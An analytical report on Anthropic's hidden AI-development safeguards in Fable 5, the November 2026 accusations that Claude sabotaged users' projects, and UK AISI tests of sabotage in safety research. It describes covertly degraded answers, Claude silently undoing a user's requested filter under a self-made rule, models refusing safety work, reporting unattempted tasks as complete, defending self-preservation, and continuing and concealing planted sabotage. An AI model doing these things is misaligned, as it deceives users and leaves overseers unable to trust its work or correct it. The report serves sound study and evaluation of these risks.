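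On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the limits visible. Its ClaudeDevs account on X then posted a longer explanation, which Willison quoted at length in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The company called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged security requests already did.

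News reports disagree about the date mainly because of time zones. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the reversal on Wednesday, while The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) put the apology on Thursday. frb's copy of the ClaudeDevs post, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, is timestamped 5:56 am UTC on 11 June. That was 10:56 pm on 10 June in California, where Anthropic is based, and late morning on 11 June in Pakistan, where The News International is published. Anthropic therefore announced the reversal on 10 June, California time, and revised the card on 11 June.

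The change to the product was due "this week", and part of the API support was due a few days later. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June because of the US export order, so most people had little chance to try the visible version before July.

In the ClaudeDevs post, Anthropic warned that the new design's visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. One commenter on the June essay had already described what looks like a false positive. Fable had handed over to Opus 4.8 while the commenter was trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine learning preprint, a task far removed from building a frontier model.

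Anthropic had apologised only for hiding the limits. Willison was glad they were now visible but thought dropping the whole category would have been much better.

### The objections and Anthropic's replies

The most common complaint was about trust. Once a company admits that it may quietly weaken some answers, users can't rule that out as the cause of any bad answer on a related subject. The damage therefore reached many more people than the 0.03% figure suggests. Because the limits were hidden, users also couldn't report false positives, which is the usual way of finding them. Anthropic had argued that there would be very few, but only Anthropic could have checked. It then conceded that users should have visibility into the safeguards, and directed them to a feedback command, a thumbs-down button and an appeal form for requests it had wrongly flagged.

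Other critics thought Anthropic was restraining competition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objecting that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while Anthropic's advantage grew. Howard suggested that the leading company should instead give up using its top model for frontier work while everyone else keeps access.

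Anthropic answered that a ban on building competing systems is standard in the industry, and that the limits did not affect most coding and machine learning work. This doesn't answer Howard's objection. If the danger comes from developers with poor safeguards, a limit ought to depend on how good a developer's safeguards are. This one depended on the subject of the request, so it treated careful and careless rivals alike. Such a rule suits a company protecting its lead at least as well as one worried about safety. But Howard's alternative would help careless developers catch up, which is what Anthropic says it fears. The reversal did not settle this dispute, since the restriction stayed in place.

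Safety researchers had a more practical worry, which was that their own work might trigger the limits. Many of them use coding agents all day, and some train models to make them safer or to study how they work inside, which can look much like ordinary model development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes asking friends in the field whether their work would trigger the limits. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable at all. These conversations took place on a single day, but they show how the policy could slow safety work even if the classifier never flagged any of it. Anthropic replied that it targets frontier development narrowly. The visible fallback helps more than that assurance, because researchers can now see when they are getting a weaker model and switch tools, although they may get the weaker model more often.

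The last objection is that Anthropic had made a model mislead the person it was working for. The essay compared this to a model sandbagging of its own accord, except that here the company was responsible. Anthropic had tried to answer this objection in advance in the original section, saying that it expected the model's behaviour to change little apart from the reduced effectiveness, and that Claude would still respond helpfully.

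How serious the hidden limits are depends partly on how they work. An add-on that makes a model worse at writing chip software leaves it much like a model that never learned the skill. A hidden instruction to hold back is worse, because the model then has information about its answer that the user lacks. The original wording doesn't describe planting errors, so "sabotage" went further than what Anthropic had disclosed. The deleted footnote might have helped here, since it dealt with the alignment of models under these safeguards.

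The hidden limits also created a problem for Anthropic's own risk assessment. Anthropic was somewhat reassured about the danger that Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers because those developers would probably notice, either from the model's visible reasoning or from "clumsy or inexplicable actions". If Anthropic deliberately causes unexplained weak answers in the same kind of work, those developers will find it harder to recognise real misbehaviour.

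### What Anthropic reported about the model's own view

Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally, but it monitors the model for signs of distress as a precaution. In section 7.6 of the card, it reported that early prototypes of the hidden limits had caused apparent distress by making the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. It then tracked distress through outward signs and the model's activations, and found that the model showed no more distress with the launched version than without the safeguards.

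The company also gave Claude models internal documents about the design and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic wrote that it had resolved the central ones by launch, but its account in section 7.6 doesn't say what they were or how it resolved them. In separate interviews, Mythos 5 asked for welfare checks on any changes made to its internals while it was running, and specifically mentioned the changes in Fable. Anthropic says the model preferred the visible fallback to the first design but still had some concerns.

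In *Fable and Mythos*, Mowshowitz did not believe the finding of no added distress, and thought the error was obvious enough to cast doubt on similar findings in the card. His objection rests on a judgement about how Claude ought to react, and he offers no competing measurement. The June essay quotes Fable calling silent degradation "considerably more uncomfortable than refusal", but the model had searched the web beforehand and probably drew some of this from the coverage. The interviews are weak evidence about what Claude experiences, if it experiences anything, but much better evidence that Anthropic had heard objections to the design before launching it.

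### Whether users could have found the limits

Suppose a research group suspects that Fable's success rate on distributed training tasks has fallen from 60% to 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard approximation for the number of tasks in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

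The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the group needs about 390 tasks on the suspect version and 390 on an unaffected one. Each is a substantial engineering task that may take hours on expensive hardware.

Detection is harder if the classifier flags only half of the test tasks, because the overall success rate then falls to 55% instead of 50%, and the group needs about 1,530 tasks on each side of the comparison. Waiting for affected requests in ordinary use would be impractical, because at 0.03% of traffic it takes about 1.3 million requests to collect 390 of them. A larger effect, such as a fall from 60% to 20%, would be much easier to find and would need only a little over 20 tasks on each side. Measuring how fast the finished code runs would also give more information than counting successes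 and failures.

Finding an unaffected version for comparison is probably the bigger obstacle. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but only selected partners could use it. Opus 4.8 is a different model, so a gap between it and Fable 5 could reflect their abilities rather than the limits. Disguising half of the tasks, for example by presenting a language model as a weather model, would help only if the classifier failed to detect the disguise.

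Even if outsiders found a clear difference, they couldn't tell what caused it. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that quiet changes to Anthropic's coding tool made it perform worse, so an ordinary product update would have been a natural explanation. Individual impressions are even less reliable. The commenter whose preprint work went to Opus 4.8 thought the answer was good and would have missed the switch without the notice.

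Another commenter on the essay argued that a state-backed group would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, and only ordinary users would be fooled. A third replied that recognising them is hard for anyone who has never seen the model's full ability. A well-funded laboratory might have detected a large effect in time, but most users had no realistic chance of doing so in the roughly two days the limits lasted.

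### The disclosure in the system card

Without section 1.5, the limits could have stayed in place for months before anyone outside Anthropic proved they existed. Anthropic volunteered the information, which counts against the idea that it hides whatever it can get away with. The disclosure also let critics read the policy, object to it and get it changed within two days.

Section 1.5 is part of the introduction and begins on page 13 of the revised card, so both Fortune reporters were a little unfair to describe the passage as buried in a 319-page document. Anthropic's omissions from its shorter texts matter more. The card's executive summary, which the changelog does not list among the revised parts, mentions the extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not those for AI development. The launch post was worse, because it listed the areas covered, promised a notice for each, and omitted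 the one area where users would get none. A customer who read only the post would have believed that users would always be told when Fable 5's limits applied. Anthropic disclosed the limits in the document that specialists read but left most of its customers with a false impression, which is a good reason to infer little from what its launch posts leave out.

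## Reduced AI research skills in Fable 5.2 and the sabotage complaints of November 2026

Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 that it had held back the skills most likely to speed up AI development directly. In June, it had failed to announce an earlier limit on AI research skills in the launch post. Two weeks after the November post, users began accusing Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects. The November limit may explain some disappointing results, but it does not explain the two best-documented complaints well.

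### The skills Anthropic held back

虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, gives two examples of the limited skills: optimising kernels for AI chips and improving the architecture of large models. Pearl reports that Arbus, the company's spokesperson, told one critic that the limit left Fable 5.2 "roughly as capable as Opus 5.5" at such work.

Kernels are often slow because they move data more than they need to. If a network multiplies a million numbers by a constant and then adds another constant to each, PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use, may run a separate kernel for each operation. Each kernel reads all the numbers from the chip's memory and writes them back. An engineer who writes a single kernel for both operations halves this memory traffic, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. On 30,000 chips, cutting the running time by 10%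 adds as much computing capacity as about 3,300 extra chips. A better architecture, meaning the arrangement of a network's layers and connections, similarly gives the developer a more capable model from the same hardware.

Anthropic had some reason to worry about the pace of this work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate, published days before the launch, that AI was making AI research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. A rival with the same tools might get a similar boost. But the limit applies equally to careful and careless rivals, as the June limits did. Howard's June objection also still applies if Anthropic's own researchers use a version without the limit. If they use the released model, the company has slowed itself down too.

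A developer can hold back a skill in at least two ways. It can leave kernel problems out of the training exercises, so that the model never gets much better at them. Or it can reward the model for mediocre answers to them, which would be much closer to sandbagging because the model may keep the ability and learn not to use it. Anthropic wrote of limiting "advances", which suggests the first method but doesn't rule out the second.

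Either way, the model's abilities are uneven. The same launch post says the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Someone who reads this and then gets a mediocre kernel from it will reasonably wonder why, especially if they missed the passage about the limit.

Anthropic also kept the visible fallback for a few AI development topics, and Opus 5.5 has a similar one. According to KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), the Opus 5.5 system card describes limits on kernel development for certain chips, with a visible switch to Opus 5. Anyone comparing Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on kernels therefore needs to check which model answered.

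### Schirano's accusation

Pietro Schirano, who runs the start-up MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic as a contractor, set off the dispute on 24 November when he wrote on X that Claude models used for research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". The post had nearly three million views by 28 November, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano said he had built a skill called DoNotSabotage, a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent. It sends work meant for Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon.

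His evidence, as reported, was his own experience and Claude's unexplained admissions that "it was a mistake". Those admissions are weak evidence because, as Breunig pointed out, models tend to apologise to angry users whatever the quality of the work.

A hypothetical example shows why an apology from Claude is weak evidence that its work was bad. Suppose Claude apologises to 95% of angry users after bad work and to 90% of them after good work. An apology then multiplies the odds that the work was bad by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely changes them. Even if Claude apologised only for real mistakes, an apology wouldn't be an admission that the mistake was deliberate.

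Schirano may still have seen something real, since he knows these models well and described a repeated pattern. But other people need the task, the model's name and the session log to check his claim. Arbus asked him for details and invited him to call, and Schirano apparently accepted. Their conversation continued in private, so the public doesn't know whether Anthropic found a cause.

### Astropulse's two image models

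虎嗅网 reports that Astropulse, a developer who makes AI tools for pixel art, doubted Schirano's post until he ran his own comparison. He had Claude and Gemini Neon each help build an image model trained on his own work. Claude's version looked worse after 24,000 training steps than Neon's did after 4,000.

An audit of the code found three faults. Image models of this kind convert the user's prompt into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, which guides the picture. Claude had frozen the text conditioning against Astropulse's instructions, so that part of the model stopped learning. It had also failed to store the text embeddings as instructed, so the program recomputed them at every step. The script also repeated its gradient accumulation four to six times in each training step. Gradient accumulation calculates adjustments to the model from several small batches of data before applying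 them together, which saves memory but takes longer.

Of these faults, only the frozen text conditioning clearly bears on picture quality. Recomputing an embedding normally gives the same numbers as storing it, only more slowly, and extra accumulation mainly slows training. These two faults could explain a slow training run, but not worse pictures after six times as many steps.

The instructions may also have been easy to misread. Storing embeddings makes sense only if the part of the system that produces them stays fixed, since otherwise they go out of date. Astropulse's two requests are compatible if he wanted to train only the layers that use the embeddings. An agent that misunderstood which part he meant could have frozen the wrong one without intending to harm the project.

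The step counts make the gap look more precise than it is. The amount of learning in a training step can differ between two scripts, because they can use different batch sizes and adjust the network by different amounts. Each assistant also built only one model, so luck could account for a lot of the gap. Astropulse's evidence would be much stronger if he had run the comparison ten times and Claude had lost nine.

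He then asked Gemini Neon to audit his other projects. MadRobot reports his conclusion that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and his claim that removing its changes made the finished model run 1.6 times faster. Anyone with the code could confirm the speed-up. His claim that Claude slowed the code deliberately is much weaker, since a reviewer can find something to make faster in most code. A fairer audit would have given Neon unlabelled code from several assistants, including Neon itself, and counted the faults in each assistant's code.

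### Kozloski's logs

Jake Kozloski, the head of the dating company Keeper AI, complained instead that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in the company's attraction model. He also accused it of deliberately sabotaging a model that estimates IQ.

凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026) describes the records that Kozloski published from Claude and the company's Slack. In them, an engineer was trying to let users choose matches by race and skin colour, and Claude apparently got in the way. Kozloski said the records showed that Claude had invented an ethical rule and then laundered it through its sub-agents, the helpers it assigns parts of a job. Pearl, who treats the account with some caution, says Claude seemed to agree to the race policy, then removed it without reporting the change.

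Kozloski's extracts are the best records behind any of the three complaints because they show a sequence of events. But he chose what to publish, and the full session might contain an objection or warning that the extracts leave out. His accusation about the IQ model needs separate evidence, since a log about skin tone can't show what happened with that model.

Many readers disliked the product, which one called a "race and iq based dating app". If the logs are accurate, Claude accepted the engineer's instruction to build the filter and then secretly undid the work. It could have openly refused, and many people would have supported it. A customer needs to know about the secret reversal however objectionable the filter was, because the next instruction Claude quietly drops might concern a medical dose or a safety check.

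### Anthropic's replies

Arbus replied to Schirano on 25 November that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while it runs the model for customers. In his longer post on 27 November, he repeated this but acknowledged an exception for the two days in June, which he called a mistake. He wrote that Claude had not been trained to sabotage work, but that it sometimes made mistakes that other agents might identify.

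The two denials cover what Anthropic might do on purpose, in training or while serving the model, but not what Claude might do without anyone intending it. Arbus suggested overcaution as an unintended cause, but he said only that "some reports" looked like it, as far as the company could tell, which leaves other reports unexplained.

He also said that overcaution was not specific to machine learning research. According to 虎嗅网, Arbus wrote that Anthropic saw it in models without the new training limit, including Opus 5.5, and in its internal work. Outsiders can test this claim. If Opus 5.5 drops instructions as often as Fable 5.2 does, the limit can't be the main cause.

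Some of the accusations also relied on old evidence. Arbus pointed out that users were sharing screenshots of the Fable 5 system card, which described the hidden limits but no longer applied to the product. Anthropic had built those limits, though, so it's not surprising that people thought it plausible that the company had done so again.

Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, rejected the reply. According to KIberblick, he argued that quietly making a model worse at tasks that compete with its maker's business is sabotage, while openly refusing them is different, though still not good. Whether the new limit is quiet in this sense depends on when the customer needs to know about it. Anthropic disclosed it at launch, but an engineer looking at a slow kernel weeks later gets no reminder. Anthropic could show a short note whenever someone asks Fable 5.2 for kernel work. A classifier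 would have to recognise such requests and would sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken note would barely inconvenience the user.

### How well each explanation fits

The complaints have different causes if one takes the published details at face value, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover all three.

| Explanation | Schirano | Astropulse | Kozloski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden degradation by Anthropic | Possible in principle; Anthropic denies it | Possible in principle; Anthropic denies it | Very unlikely, since a dating filter is not frontier AI development |
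| Training-time limit | Possible if he used a 5.2 model for kernels or architecture | Poor fit with ignored instructions and basic faults in a training script | No fit |
| Ordinary mistake | Possible | Good fit | Poor fit with agreeing to a change and then removing it |
| Overcaution | Possible | Weak fit, because the reported faults show no self-made rule | Good fit with the removal |
| Deliberate sabotage by Claude | No evidence beyond his impression | No evidence of intent | Close to it in behaviour, if the logs are complete |

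The training-time limit is the weakest explanation here, although it is the only one that Anthropic admits to. It caps how good Claude can be at certain difficult tasks. Even much weaker models can store some numbers when plainly asked to, so the limit shouldn't make Claude ignore that request. The limit also applies only to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so it can't explain anything that happened with an earlier model or with Opus 5.5.

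Ordinary mistakes become more likely when a model takes the initiative, as Claude did in Breunig's experiments. If a user mentions that training seems slow, the model might change the batch size, the learning rate and which part of the network it trains. The next result then can't be compared with the last one, and anyone who later finds the changes may think the model was hiding them. Breunig saw the same behavior in other developers' models, so it is unlikely to be deliberate sabotage particular to Claude, although this evidence comes from one person's projects.

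Kozloski's case is the hardest for Anthropic. Claude might have removed the race policy out of overcaution, but the way it did so could still be sabotage. A model acts covertly when it forms its own rule and follows it against the user's instructions without saying so, whether or not the rule is reasonable. Anthropic advises having Claude review its own rules, but this helps only users who already suspect that a rule exists.

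### Du's experiment with Claude Code

Within days of the first complaints, Xinya Du of the University of Texas at Dallas tested part of the accusation. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) keeps the model and task the same and changes only what the instructions say about how the code will be used. Du tested Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Some sessions included only the task. A second group added a statement that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third added both that statement and one that no human would review the code. Du later added a fourth version, which stated that the code would become training data but that a staff engineer would check every line and sign off by name.

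The main task came from KernelBench, a set of problems in which the model rewrites a piece of PyTorch code with its own kernels. A session succeeded only if the kernel compiled, gave correct results on new random inputs and ran faster than PyTorch. In a second task, Claude had to find one planted bug in the training script of nanoGPT, a small language model. Du's test program then ran the repaired script for 2,500 iterations and checked whether its error fell within the range expected from a clean version.

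| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernels, 8 problems, 20-minute limit | Success fell from 92% with the plain task to 69% when no human would review the code |
| Kernels, 36 other problems, 20-minute limit | The gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better |
| Kernels, 60-minute limit | About nine in ten succeeded under each of the four descriptions |
| nanoGPT bug | Claude fixed it in all 162 sessions |

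The time limit probably explains most of the first result, which had looked like strong support for the accusers. KIberblick reports that 39% of the sessions without human review ran into the 20-minute limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones. Timeouts therefore rose by 34 percentage points, while success fell by 23 points. Success could fall by less than timeouts rose because some interrupted sessions had already saved a working kernel. Five of seven such kernels passed.

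The confidence interval in the second run was wide enough to include a fall as large as the first one, so that run settled little. The 60-minute run is more informative. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes the study as updated on 4 December, when it covered 855 sessions. With more time, the difference in success almost disappeared, but sessions without human review still took 25% longer and 22% more turns. The version with a named reviewer was slightly quicker than the plain task, but the difference was not statistically significant.

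Claude therefore worked more when it believed nobody would check the code. 虎嗅网 also reports that Claude wrote about a quarter more code and ran more commands. A lazy or reluctant model would probably do less. Du suggests that Claude may have been checking its own work, but the cause has not been established. Customers might still object because extra turns cost money even if the result is the same.

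The study is weaker evidence against sandbagging than it first appears. A kernel passed if it beat PyTorch by any margin, so a model could hold back most of its ability and still pass. The plain task was also AI development work, so if Claude underperformed on all such work, every group would have been affected equally and the comparison would not have revealed it. Claude fixed the nanoGPT bug every time, so that task was too easy to show any differences.

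KIberblick lists other gaps. Du didn't test Fable 5.2, which has the training-time limit, or any model from another company. Du also included no task unrelated to AI, so sessions might run longer whenever Claude is told that no human will look. In the first kernel run, comments in the test script revealed the study's purpose. The comments were the same for every group, but Claude might have reacted to them differently depending on what else it had read.

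### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would give Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini Neon the same tasks, with the same tools and plenty of time. It would include Fable 5.1 because that model came out before the limit. Each task would be paired with another that needs the same skills for a different purpose. For example, one task might be to write a kernel that speeds up a language model, and the other to write one that speeds up a simulation of air flowing over a wing. Requests like Kozloski's would also need pairs, such as a dating filter for skin colour and one for height.

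Each task would include several explicit instructions, such as "store the embeddings" or "leave the learning rate alone". Automatic tests would measure the result. Human graders who didn't know which model had done the work would count the broken instructions and check whether the model had reported each one. The researchers would publish the complete logs, including those of sub-agents, so nobody had to rely on a few chosen screenshots.

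The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Hidden degradation | Fable 5.2 does worse on the same code when the request mentions frontier AI |
| Training-time limit | Fable 5.2 improves on Fable 5.1 in general coding but not in kernel work, whatever the stated purpose |
| Ordinary mistakes | Faults are about as common in both twins, and rival models make them too |
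| Overcaution | Instructions get lost more often in long sessions, and the logs show Claude following a rule it wrote itself |
| Deliberate sabotage by Claude | Harmful faults cluster in the AI tasks, and Claude's final reports conceal them |

Suppose Fable 5.1 solves 60% of both the general and the kernel tasks, while Fable 5.2 solves 75% of the general tasks and 61% of the kernel tasks. Fable 5.2 would then have gained 15 points in general coding but only one in kernel work. The 14-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much kernel performance users lose because of the limit, assuming that kernel skills would otherwise have improved as much as general ones.

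Detecting a rise in broken instructions from 10% to 20% would take a manageable number of sessions. The formula applied earlier to the June limits gives about 196 sessions per group. Five models and two versions of each task make ten groups, or roughly 2,000 sessions, compared with 855 in Du's study. The sessions should cover many different tasks, because repeating one task 196 times would mostly show how the models handle that task.

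Unfinished work needs its own category. Zafar argues that checking an agent's work can show that it succeeded, show that it failed, or be inconclusive. If Du's first results had listed timeouts separately from failed kernels, the 25% fall would have looked much less like sabotage to readers.

Hidden degradation and sabotage by the model would still be hard to tell apart in this experiment, because either could make Claude worse only when the subject is AI. The logs might help if Claude's visible reasoning mentioned a plan to hold back, but the absence of such a plan wouldn't prove much. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to repeat the tasks with the same weights outside Anthropic's normal service. If the gap disappeared, something in the service would be the likely cause, and if it remained, the cause would lie in the model or its training.

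## Tests of whether Claude refuses or undermines AI safety research

The people who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 inferred this from disappointing results. UK AISI had already spent about a year testing Claude more systematically, by giving it research tasks that offer an easy chance to cheat and examining what it does. These tests concern safety research inside an AI company, so they can't show what happened to an image model or a dating app. But AI companies use their current models to help build and check the next ones, and a model that secretly weakened those checks could leave its successors more dangerous.

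### How UK AISI builds a scenario

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The instructions tell Claude that it is an internal version of Claude Code, working as a research assistant at Anthropic. A second language model, called the evaluator, plays the user and invents the output of every tool that Claude calls. If Claude asks for a list of files, for example, the evaluator writes a plausible one.

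The institute built this on Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released for running simulated tests. In its basic form, Petri often produced unrealistic sessions, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers therefore inspected the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers, and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long conversations.

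Each scenario combines four factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Research motive | Safety-relevant, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or general, such as improving its mathematics |
| Activity | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors for live traffic |
| Threat of replacement | The model being changed has Claude's own name, or it is a different candidate model |
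| Autonomy | Claude works alone, or it helps a user step by step |

In one combination, Claude must write training examples to make a model with its own name less likely to resist being shut down, and no user is present. Claude could do the job well, refuse, or sabotage the work by writing examples that look fine but teach the model nothing. If the researchers then change the purpose of the training to improving the model's mathematics and keep everything else the same, they can see whether the purpose affected what Claude did.

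The evaluator can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, which it often does after Claude refuses or says the scenario looks like a test. One scenario can have several branches, so the refusal rate depends on how the researchers count them. If Claude refuses in the first of three branches and helps in the other two, the rate is 100% by the "any branch" measure, 33% averaged across the three, and 0% for the last branch. Souly and colleagues recorded all three.

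A language model then judges each session, using notes on what good work looks like in that scenario and how a model might sabotage it. The researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune this judge against, so they relied on human review of the transcripts for their final results.

### Refusals in the first study and afterwards

The first study covered Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The judge flagged a few sessions as sabotage. Reviewers read some of them and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had reasonably explained why it did less than the best possible work. The researchers could not completely rule out sabotage in these sessions, but they thought the models had probably misunderstood the task.

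Open refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview (the pre-release version) frequently declined to help. Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The motive for the research affected refusals most. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused safety-relevant research much more often than general research, and on average it made no difference whether the work threatened to replace them.

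Some of the models' reasons for refusing were better than others. Sometimes they objected that an AI system should not help to train itself, or should not change a live product without human approval. Anthropic would presumably welcome those objections. At other times they objected to the research itself, arguing that self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they see fit. These objections to the research are more worrying than the number of refusals, because a less candid model with the same views would have a motive for sabotage.

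The test itself may have provoked some refusals. The evaluator was instructed to convince the model that the task was against the model's interests, and it sometimes changed harmless tasks to do so. For example, it turned a task about mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework for them. When the researchers removed this pressure from the general research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more.

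The models also refused in ordinary use. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help the institute's staff format some text for the study because the research involved deception. Another time, a researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would believe they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with that explanation.

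When the models worked alone, they had a tool for reporting that a task was complete. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often used it without having attempted the task. Two or three automatic reminders to continue sometimes got them to attempt it. A company that ran many such agents and counted the tasks reported as complete could easily mistake these refusals for finished work.

Refusals had almost disappeared by April 2026, when Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 refused almost none of the tasks, but all four models sometimes completed only part of the work.

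Partial completion is harder to interpret than refusal. Suppose a researcher asks for 200 training examples on four topics, and Claude writes 150 and skips one topic. If Claude explains that it objects to the missing topic, this is a partial refusal, and the researcher can give that topic to somebody else. If Claude stopped early, it is an ordinary failure. If Claude left the topic out on purpose and reported the whole job as done, it has sabotaged the research.

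UK AISI measured partial refusals in its June tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the results in the system card. Mythos 5 partially refused 7.2% of safety research tasks, compared with 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. The near-zero refusal rate in April therefore did not mean full cooperation.

### What zero cases in 297 scenarios can rule out

The April study used a much larger set of scenarios, 297 in total according to UK AISI's blog post of the same title, and the model worked alone in all of them. None of the four models tested (the two above and the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) sabotaged the research unprompted. The automatic judge again flagged some sessions, but the institute reviewed them by hand and attributed the flags to errors by the judge.

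Zero cases do not imply a rate of zero. If a model sabotages a fraction *p* of tasks, and each scenario is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 297 scenarios is:

(1 − p)²⁹⁷

With *p* at 1%, the chance of passing the whole test is about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the result can't exclude sabotage rates below roughly 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same limit. A model that sabotaged one task in a thousand would pass about 74% of the time, and a company that gave it 100,000 similar tasks would end up with around 100 sabotaged ones.

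The scenarios were not independent, though, because UK AISI built them by varying the same few factors. If Claude behaves well when it writes training data about self-preservation, it will probably also behave well when it summarises experiments on the same topic, so the second scenario adds less information than the first.

A standard correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 297 scenarios form 27 families of 11, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. (These numbers are invented.) The effective number of independent scenarios is:

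297 ÷ (1 + (11 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 50

The test could then exclude only rates above about 6%. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be about 2%. Adding new kinds of research task would help far more than repeating the same scenarios, which wouldn't help much.

These limits also hold only if the judge and the reviewers recognise all sabotage. If they notice only half of it, the 1% limit becomes 2%. They would be most likely to miss subtle sabotage, since a slightly worse choice of monitor can look like a matter of taste.

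However, UK AISI designed the scenarios to tempt the model. Most real research tasks offer less motive for sabotage, so it should be less frequent in everyday work than in these tests, unless the model sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught. Souly and colleagues listed that possibility among the limitations of the first study.

### Continuing sabotage that has already begun

A test that always returns zero can't show whether one model is more dangerous than another. For the April study, UK AISI therefore added a second test, in which the sabotage has already started. A separate model writes a realistic session where an AI assistant begins to undermine research. The institute cuts the session off partway through and gives it to Claude as if it were a record of Claude's own earlier work.

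In an invented scenario, Claude is labelling examples for a safety classifier. In the history, it reasons that the classifier would restrict future models, then mislabels 40 of the first 100 examples. Claude now has to label the next 100. It can point out and correct the wrong labels, or keep mislabelling, which counts as actively continuing the sabotage.

UK AISI ran this test in April and again for the Mythos 5 system card in June. It also checked for concealment, where the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The concealment figures cover only cases where the model continued the sabotage and the history included reasoning.

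| Model | Continued, April | Continued, June | Concealed, April | Concealed, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not included | 5–8% | Not included |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not included | 5–8% | Not included |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% | 65% | 68% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% | No cases | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | Not included | 1% | Not included | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Not included | 14% | Not included | 69% |

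Results from the April and June rounds are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2%, but the April round tested a pre-release version, while the June round tested the released model and used new methods to make the scenarios realistic. Either change could explain the drop. In the June round, which tested both models in the same way, Mythos 5's rate was 14%, seven times Mythos Preview's. Using Mythos Preview's April rate instead would understate the difference as twofold.

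The June gap is also much less likely to be due to chance. If all trials were independent, a difference between 7% and 3% would need about 230 trials per model to be statistically significant, and a difference between 7% and 4% would need about 440. A difference between 14% and 2% would need about 40. The concealment figures are less reliable because they describe so few cases. If Mythos Preview had 300 trials in June, 2% would be six sessions, and four of those would give a figure close to 68%.

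The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the April results a troubling pattern and a sign of scheming, which usually means that a model pursues hidden goals while pretending to cooperate. The continuation rate alone doesn't justify inferring scheming, because Claude didn't choose to start the sabotage in these sessions, and language models tend to continue in whatever style their context sets. Imitation could account for much of the continuation.

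Imitation explains the concealment less well, since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rarely concealed what they were doing in the same test. UK AISI did not know the cause. Mythos 5 had almost the same concealment rate as Mythos Preview, so the cause seems to have persisted from one Mythos model to the next.

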